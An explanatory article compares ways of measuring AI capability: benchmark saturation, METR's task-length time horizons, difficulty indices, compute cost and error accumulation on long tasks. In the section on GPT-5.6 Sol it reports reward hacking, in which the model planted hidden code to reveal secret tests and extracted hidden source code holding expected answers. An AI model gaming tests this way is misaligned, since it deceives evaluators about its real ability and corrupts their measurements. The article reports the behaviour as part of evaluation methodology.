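# Measuring AI capability by task length, task difficulty or compute cost

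## Why AI progress needs a scale, and the three on offer

Measuring AI capability means putting numbers on what AI systems can do, so that people can compare one system with another, and this year's systems with those of five years ago. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can now, with the right tools, write software, search the web and work through research mathematics. They have no equivalent of horsepower for engines. Researchers have proposed three candidates: the time a task would take a person, the difficulty of the task for AI systems, and the computation a system uses to solve it. The argument for each starts with the weakness of the usual measure, the test score.

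### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An evaluator runs a system on every task and reports the percentage it completed successfully. That percentage describes only the system's performance on those tasks under those conditions. It doesn't measure how hard the tasks were, so a system may deserve more credit for 30% on one benchmark than for 90% on another.

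AI systems went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in about fourteen months. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the top level, began with 50 problems. Epoch published two and kept 48 for scoring, so each is worth about two percentage points. A system may reason at length and run code before it submits one answer, which a program marks right or wrong, with no partial credit. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best system in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (three problems) and most other leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems,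 or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September 2026, OpenAI's newest model had scored 97.6%, according to the results table in the company's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The rise is real, but these figures do not all come from quite the same test. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) tenfold, because models kept reaching it. Nineteen of the original fifty Tier 4 problems were flawed, and in June 2026 Epoch corrected twelve of them and removed the other seven, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records. Astra's 97.6% is 40 of the 41 private problems that remained. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. This probably matters less than it seems, because GPT-5.4 Pro did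 better, if anything, on the problems that Epoch had held back (55% against 25%, a gap that chance could explain), and Astra, which missed only one problem, must have solved nearly all the held-back ones too.

A benchmark on which the best system scores 40 out of 41 is saturated, meaning that scores are too high for it to distinguish that system from a better one. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the emblematic case. In OpenAI's table, six recent models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on a version of GPQA. The same six range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out work at a computer's command line. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lowest of the six on Terminal-Bench 4.0, though it came second on GPQA.

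Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation to growing competence and, probably, to test questions in the training data. Either way, someone then has to write a harder test, on which scores start near the bottom again. They start low partly because of how the tasks are selected. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that benchmark creators often choose tasks because current models fail at them. The problems in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, were filtered against the best models of the time.

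Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces the successor to Tier 4, a set of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. A chart that joined scores from one benchmark to the next would show a single system's mathematical ability falling from 97.6% to 3%.

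Trends on one benchmark also don't carry over to another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 with a chart of speech recognition scores, who might have guessed the 2015 scores but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. No single test covers the whole period either, because questions easy enough to measure GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely finish a coherent paragraph, are far too easy for recent models. Tracking progress over many years therefore requires a common scale for different tests.

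### Three candidates for the axis

Human time is how long a task takes a skilled person, as measured or estimated by an evaluator. Its great advantage is that it applies to practically any task. The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used range from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, and speeding up a trading program with custom code for a graphics chip takes eight hours. METR, the nonprofit behind their paper, expresses a system's capability as a time horizon, the human time of tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. This measure relies on the empirical assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, which may not hold.

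AI difficulty is how hard a task is for AI systems, and researchers infer it from a table of which systems succeeded and which failed. A task that every system solves is easy and one that only the newest systems solve is hard, regardless of how long a person would need for it. Researchers use the same table to rate each system's ability. Two systems that never ran on the same benchmark can still be compared if a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this as stitching benchmarks together, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is the ongoing result. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty affects the predicted chance of success. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would therefore change no predictions. Because the scale has no natural zero and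 no unit, a rating of 166 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other systems' ratings.

The third candidate is compute cost, which is how many tokens, seconds or dollars a system needs to solve a task. This scale concerns inference compute, the computation used each time the finished model runs. Training compute is the computation the developer uses to make the model before release. Forecasters have long tracked training compute, and Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that the amount used in AI training had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, but it measures only what developers put in. Inference compute can vary widely for a single model. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Astra scores 43 on the company's general index at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, without retraining, while the running time rises from 3.1 minutes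 to 19.2. Systems with equal scores can also differ widely in compute cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on that index at about 40% of the cost per task. Price is only a proxy for computation, since it also includes the seller's margin.

### A long sum, a picture puzzle and a lock

Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand, using the method taught in primary school, requires 50 × 50 = 2,500 single-digit products and then the addition of fifty long rows. At three seconds each, the products alone take about two hours, and a careful person would need much longer, although no single step requires any thought. An ordinary computer does the whole calculation in far less than a thousandth of a second, and a language model that can run code can get the answer with very little compute.

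A small picture puzzle is the opposite sort of task. It shows a few grids of coloured squares, each beside an altered copy, and the solver must work out the rule behind the alterations and apply it to a new grid. A person may see the rule in seconds, but someone who doesn't see it can't get there by diligence, because there is no routine to follow. Second Thoughts noted that in 2025 the leading models failed almost completely at puzzles of this kind in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, though people could often solve them in a few minutes. OpenAI now reports a score of 95.0% for Astra on the same benchmark, so the earlier gap between people and machines was evidently specific to the systems of that time.

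A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and even a child can understand the instruction to try them all. At two seconds a try, this takes at most about five and a half hours. With six dials, it takes up to 23 days without sleep. Each added dial multiplies the work by ten without making the task harder to understand. This is search: generating candidates and checking them until one works. A smarter person can't try the settings any faster, but someone who learns to feel the dials click can use that skill instead of searching and open the lock in minutes.

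The sum and the four-dial lock take people much longer than the puzzle. The puzzle is much harder than the sum for 2025 AI models with a tool for running code. A few more dials are enough to make the lock require more computation than either the sum or the puzzle.

### General intelligence with a time limit

The idea of ranking AI by human time came from forecasting. Kwa and colleagues credit 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who related the training compute of future models to the length of the tasks AI would need to master before it could transform society. The direct precursor of METR's measure is a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Ngo wanted to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. He used the term *t*-AGI for a system that outperforms the majority of experts at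 most kinds of mental work when each expert has a time limit of *t*.

A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at trivia and at recognising objects in images. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about short passages and look up facts, and a one-hour AGI would sit exams, diagnose patients and do most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-day AGI would review scientific papers and develop new apps. A one-month AGI would found a company or write an operating system, and a one-year AGI would do basically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects, even a proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts. Ngo chose experts as the comparison because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding is hardly a defined achievement. He also extended the notation to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people who work together for time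 *t*, and he typically used "superintelligence" to mean a system that could outdo eight billion people working for a year.

In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. In the comments on the post, he made a guess he called "very haphazard", that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which means doubling every five or six months.

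This definition counts only the human's time. Ngo set aside how much computation the machine uses because he expected that the obstacle would usually be getting a machine to do a task at all, and that a system that could do it would need a negligible share of the world's computing power. This is plausible for most office work but false for opening a combination lock with enough dials.

A commenter on the post raised a good objection, using the string theorist Edward Witten as an example. Witten can answer some questions in one second that no AI of the time could answer, but he draws on many years of thought to do so, and it seems odd to call such a question a one-second task. Ngo replied that one would have to cherry-pick the questions. METR later dealt with part of the problem by timing people who know the field but have not seen the particular task before. The commenter also argued that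 what a person does during a month-long task matters. Summarising a 10,000-page book and developing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a month, yet the commenter expected language models to manage the summary soon and the sensor never. Ngo accepted that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but he maintained, as a testable prediction, that it would become able to do them closer together in time than one would expect without his framework.

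### What people want to know

The simplest use of a scale is to show which of two systems is better. This requires only an ordering, but the ordering can depend on the type of work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

It is harder to say how much better one AI system is than to say which is better, because the answer needs a unit. Percentage scores are a poor unit. A rise from 6% to 13% and a rise from 90% to 97% are both seven points, but nobody knows whether they are equal gains in capability. Hours and dollars allow ratios, such as "twice as long" or "half the price", while an index without a true zero allows only differences.

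Measuring the pace of AI progress requires a unit that keeps its meaning from GPT-2 to the present, and tasks hard enough for the newest systems. Changing the scale does not provide such tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* already describes METR's time-horizon measurement as saturated.

Employers and governments mostly want to know what work they could hand over to AI. Human time seems well suited to this question because people already plan and pay for work by the hour. Second Thoughts objects that the tasks METR timed are tidy and self-contained, with clear success criteria and little or no interaction with other people, so a system that can do an hour of such work may not be able to do an hour of someone's actual job. Even if it can, the employer still needs to know how often it fails and what each attempt costs.

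## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR's time horizon expresses an AI system's performance on a set of tasks as a length of human work. METR times people on the tasks, runs the system on the same tasks several times, and finds the task length at which the system's predicted success rate falls to 50%. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in timing people, because they differ in speed, many give up, and tests that last for days are expensive to run.

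### Three collections of tasks

METR draws its tasks from three collections because none of them alone covers the range from the weakest systems to the strongest. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contains 66 single-step software tasks that each take a person between one and 30 seconds. One task is to pick the file most likely to contain a password from four choices, including "credentials.txt". Kwa and colleagues wrote these tasks because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored zero on everything longer, and they couldn't measure a horizon for a system with no successes.

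HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers the middle of the range. Its first version has 97 tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. RE-Bench adds seven research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. In one of them, the numerical codes that a language model uses for its words have been scrambled, and the solver must restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

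According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current suite has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that a system could exploit. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

A task must also be one coherent piece of work, which excludes much of the work that is long only because there is a lot of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation publishes its estimates, treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Finding a few sentences in ten million words of text doesn't count as a long task either, because many people could divide the text among themselves. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes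 a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Timing the people

For HCAST, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. For SWAA, METR's own staff used a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds several seconds, too many for timing a two-second task. The first version of the suite uses more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

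When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, multiplying the times together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of people. If three people need one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 3.7. The geometric mean gives one very slow person less influence on the result. A note METR published on the method's limitations estimates that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

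People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR leaves the failures out when it calculates a task's human time. Kwa and colleagues excluded them because many seemed to have little to do with the difficulty of the task. People lacked the right expertise, got bored, or gave up because METR's payment scheme made it more profitable to move on to another task. But ignoring failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) gives the example of two tasks, one that takes from one to ten hours, depending on the person, and another that takes from one to a hundred. METR mostly stopped people after eight hours, so only those who needed less time than that would finish either task, and both tasks would end up with about the same rating.

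METR could instead treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Medical researchers handle incomplete records this way, using a method called survival analysis. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, said that METR would need many more attempts per task to use the failures well.

RE-Bench avoids the problem by fixing the time and measuring the quality of the work. People had eight hours to score as high as they could. An AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

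Some tasks have no usable timings. In the first version, METR's researchers estimated the human time of 21 HCAST tasks from informal test runs and the length of similar tasks. METR now relies on estimates for most of the longest tasks, and has human timings for only five of the 31 rated at eight hours or more.

abstractapplic wrote one of the tasks without a successful timing and describes how thin the evidence for its length was. METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and it paid both of them more if the number was higher. The contributor vouches for their honesty but doesn't trust the estimate, because METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten. When abstractapplic removed every estimated task from the 2025 data, the trend over time hardly changed. The likely explanation is that AI systems of that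 period failed most of these tasks anyway, so it made little difference whether METR listed them at ten hours or 18. That reassurance lapses once systems begin to solve them.

### From repeated runs to a success curve

METR runs each AI system six times on every task (about eight times in the original study). Software around the model, called a harness, lets the model run commands and see the results, up to a limit on tokens and time. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so if a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark, usually the score the human contractors had to reach. Programs flag runs in which the system may have cheated, and human reviewers decide what to do about them. To stop groups of similar tasks from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine variants of one task count as much as three separate tasks.

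METR then fits a success curve, which predicts the system's chance of success from the human time of a task:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance means odds of one to one and log-odds of zero. The base-2 logarithm of human time rises by one each time the task length doubles, so every doubling lowers the log-odds by *b*. Fitting the model means finding the values of *a* and *b* that best match the system's successes and failures. A large *b* means the chance of success drops sharply as tasks get longer.

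The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the log-odds are zero, so *a* equals *b* × log₂(horizon). This allows a more convenient version of the formula:

log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(horizon ÷ human time)

If a system has a horizon of 240 minutes and a *b* of 0.6, a one-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That means odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance of success. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%.

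| Human time of the task | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 64 hours | −2.4 | 8% |

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. An 80% chance is odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, and halving 240 minutes that many times leaves about 48. The 80% horizon in this example is therefore about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, in line with the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found for real systems.

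The curve gives a 99% horizon of a little over one minute, but that number is unreliable. METR estimates in its note on limitations that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could succeed on more than 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Even the 80% horizon is read from the same curve rather than measured separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can flatten when a system gets better at very long tasks, and the system's 80% horizon can then fall even though it has become no worse at short tasks.

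A 50% horizon describes average success on tasks of that length, and success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model had succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who gives such a system a two-hour task is therefore uncertain mainly about which kind of task it is, and if the system fails, trying again often won't help.

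The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can run. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A system with a two-hour horizon may therefore need much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours. Running all night does not raise a system's horizon if it produces nothing useful.

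### Whose time it is

Rein told Filan that timing people picked at random would not be very informative, because they don't do this kind of work in real life. METR therefore times people who know the field. Filan pointed out a drawback. Many people can multiply 67 by 34 by hand in a couple of minutes, and someone who has studied calculus may solve a simple differential equation in the same time. The equation seems harder because far fewer people can solve it, but timing only people who can do a task doesn't capture that difference.

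Rein replied that this was more or less the intention. AI systems could already solve olympiad mathematics problems while failing at mundane jobs with many steps, and METR wanted a measure that factors out expertise and more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires. He presented this as an intuition and called the matter an open question. The task suite doesn't follow the idea strictly. Rein conceded that one of its long tasks, breaking a modified version of an old method for computing digital fingerprints of files, takes more expertise than patience.

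A skilled professional who is new to a project can also be far slower than someone who works on it every day. Kwa and colleagues measured this gap by comparing how long maintainers (the people who look after the code) and outside contractors took to resolve the same real issues in one of METR's own code repositories. Two issues that each took a maintainer five minutes took contractors 81 and 93 minutes. Across the four issues for which both times exist, the contractors took between five and 18 times as long. The low end of that range comes from an issue on which the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, so the usual gap for finished work may be closer to the high end, but four issues from one repository are a very small sample.

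A separate check gave a similar result. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software projects, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR gave contractors four repairs estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and the repairs took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

The success rates of AI systems on the repository issues fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The issue that took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 required simple comments in ten files, and none of the three AI systems that METR tried completed it in about 30 runs. Neither the contractors nor the AI systems knew the project, but the contractors often didn't know the tools either, while the AI systems knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code.

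If this ratio held generally, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take someone who knows the project between seven and 24 minutes. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Its tasks need less background knowledge than most real work, which should narrow the gap between contractors and experienced staff within the suite, but that doesn't help someone who wants to apply the horizon to an established project.

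The measured times also differ from those of ordinary work in other ways. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or figuring out how to submit an answer. But the contractors were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times.

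### Witkin's objection

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such problems make the measure almost meaningless. He mainly criticises the human sample. The HCAST team recruited its 140 contractors primarily through the professional networks of METR's employees, and by his count the original suite had around three successful timings per task, many of them from the same people. He considers it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers in general.

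How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If the times are too long for some tasks and too short for others, the errors largely cancel out, because the curve draws on well over a hundred tasks. METR reports in its note that adding random noise to the human times barely affected the trend. A consistent error doesn't cancel out. If the contractors take one and a half times as long as typical professionals, every horizon is one and a half times too long, but the ratios between systems' horizons stay the same. Witkin's objection is therefore strong against reading a horizon literally as hours of professional work, and much weaker against comparing AI systems that ran on the same tasks.

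He also objects that METR paid the contractors by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. They received $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest. By Witkin's own description, the speed bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $75 an hour would earn $75 by taking an extra hour but might lose a $300 bonus. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or quit. The payments were far from ideal, but it isn't clear that they made the times too long.

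Motivation matters more when AI systems are compared with the contractors themselves. Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the contractors' attempts and got a human time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because so many people quit. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on an online forum, concerns a horizon defined as the task length at which an AI system's success curve crosses the human one. By that definition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with METR's contractors. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. METR's own definition avoids this instability because it uses a fixed success rate instead of the human one.

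Witkin also criticises the tasks. Many of the HCAST tasks have solutions on the internet, which AI systems may have memorised in training. He couldn't tell how many of those tasks METR had used, but Kwa had already said in a reply to abstractapplic that, of 91 HCAST tasks, 35 had public solutions and 32 were fully private. When abstractapplic used just the fully private HCAST tasks and SWAA, the forecast date for AI systems that can do a month of work moved back by only about half a year. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the trend. But Kwa warned that so few tasks give very wide margins of error, so memorisation may still have raised the horizons of individual systems.

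Witkin also draws on METR's own work on realism, in which Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a mistake that can't be undone. No AI system in the chart that Witkin cites succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made that its headline result. But messier tasks tend to be longer, so part of the low success rate reflects their length. After allowing for length, each additional messy feature lowered success by about eight percentage points, and AI systems improved at a similar pace on both halves. A more serious limitation is that no task in the suite had more than eight of the 16 features. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper has between nine and 15, which is more than any task in the suite.

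METR acknowledges much of this in its note on limitations. It says that top engineers would be faster than the contractors, that the tasks are tidier than real work, and that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. For example, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a computer screen and operating it than on software tasks. METR also says that an employer can't delegate every task below the 50% horizon to AI, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. It still defends the long-run trend, because even a large constant error in the human times wouldn't change the slope.

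### Too few long tasks

That defence depends on having enough tasks near each system's horizon. To find the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. The first suite had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best systems of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six of the tasks that take two to four hours. The fitted curve therefore put its horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model had succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours.

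Such tasks are scarce mainly because they are expensive. Kwa wrote in the reply to abstractapplic that METR had spent more than $150,000 on timing people, on top of what it paid for the tasks, and had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable.

METR shows the uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. It repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data, fits the curve again each time, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. With the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. With the enlarged suite, the estimate was five hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from two hours and 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. These intervals account only for variation in which tasks and runs are sampled, not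 for possible errors in the human times.

Changing the tasks can considerably alter the estimate for the same AI system. When METR changed suites, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The fitting method also affects the estimate, though less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Correcting it reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

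*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate systems that obviously differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) was clearly more capable than GPT-4 (March 2023), yet their intervals overlap substantially. The post raises the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which might be ahead of all its rivals by an amount nobody can determine. The criticism is fair for single estimates, but overlapping intervals exaggerate the difficulty of comparing two systems, because much of the error is shared. If METR happens to have picked easy tasks, for example, every system's horizon rises together. The ranking is therefore somewhat more certain than the individual figures. METR's note still says there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

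The problem gets worse as systems approach the top of the suite. Suppose that all 31 of the longest tasks took exactly eight hours and that *b* were 0.6. A system that solved 60% of them would have a horizon of about 13 hours. One that solved 80%, or six more tasks, would have a horizon of about 40 hours, three times as long. The lengths of most of these tasks are estimated rather than timed, so errors in the estimates would directly affect the horizons of the best systems.

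METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The next month, scoring rules mattered more than anything else in METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

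METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from five to 40 hours. If cheating runs count as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

None of the three rules quite measures a model's ability. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting its cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains the very wide interval. The amount of cheating may also depend on how METR worded its prompts and instructions.

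METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research work.

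## Why longer tasks tend to defeat AI systems

The success curve shows how fast a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation treats a task as a chain of *n* steps. If the system gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*.

The 50% length is the value of *n* at which *pⁿ* equals 0.5. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*. The top of that fraction is −0.693, and when errors are rare, the bottom is almost exactly minus the error rate, so:

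50% length ≈ 0.693 ÷ error rate per step

A system that gets 1% of steps wrong has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, it has an even chance of completing 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

Such improvements barely show up on short tests. A rise from 99% to 99.5% on single steps looks like noise, yet it doubles the length of task the system can complete, from 69 steps to 138. A rise from 80% to 90% looks much larger but takes the system only from about three steps to fewer than seven. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that slowing progress on short benchmarks is compatible with exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. The paper notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where a slide called language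 models of the usual kind "doomed". The formula does imply that a system with any fixed error rate will almost certainly fail on a long enough task, but error rates have fallen.

The choice between measuring error rate and task length also affects how far ahead the best models seem to be. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. Since the success rate can't exceed 100%, cheap models will eventually serve this engineer almost as well as the best ones. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task. Task length has no upper limit, so the best models can stay ahead indefinitely.

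### A running total

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. Because they supplied both the plan and the information the model needed, any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

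The experiment used seven models from two openly available families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 1% error rate per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake. Models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

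Accuracy on individual turns also fell during a run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had reported before, so one wrong total didn't automatically make the next one wrong. They suspected either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone had almost no effect, but earlier mistakes still led to more mistakes. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

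Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It isn't clear whether this was because of the training or because the models were no longer given their earlier reasoning. Telling models to check their previous answers helped much less.

In a final experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the chain formula held, these lengths would correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 540 for Gemini. On a test of single steps, the three models would score 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, and the differences would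 seem unimportant. The lengths are approximate because the leading models had only 20 to 50 trials each.

### Recovering from mistakes

Some mistakes make a task fail, such as a wrong total in the final answer, but others can be fixed along the way, such as a bug in a program. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents (systems that act through software tools over many steps) repaired code, worked at a computer's command line or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one, and the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of those runs.

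In the coding and command-line runs, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This resembles what Sinha and colleagues found, but nobody planted these errors. A difficult stretch of work, or one misunderstanding that affects several decisions, would also make errors cluster this way. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Coding agents often failed to notice their mistakes, but the software they were working on exposed them. Command-line agents noticed theirs more often but stayed stuck. Recovery can also be much rarer. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later repaired only 18.7% of its wrong steps in two other sets of tasks, as judged by another AI model.

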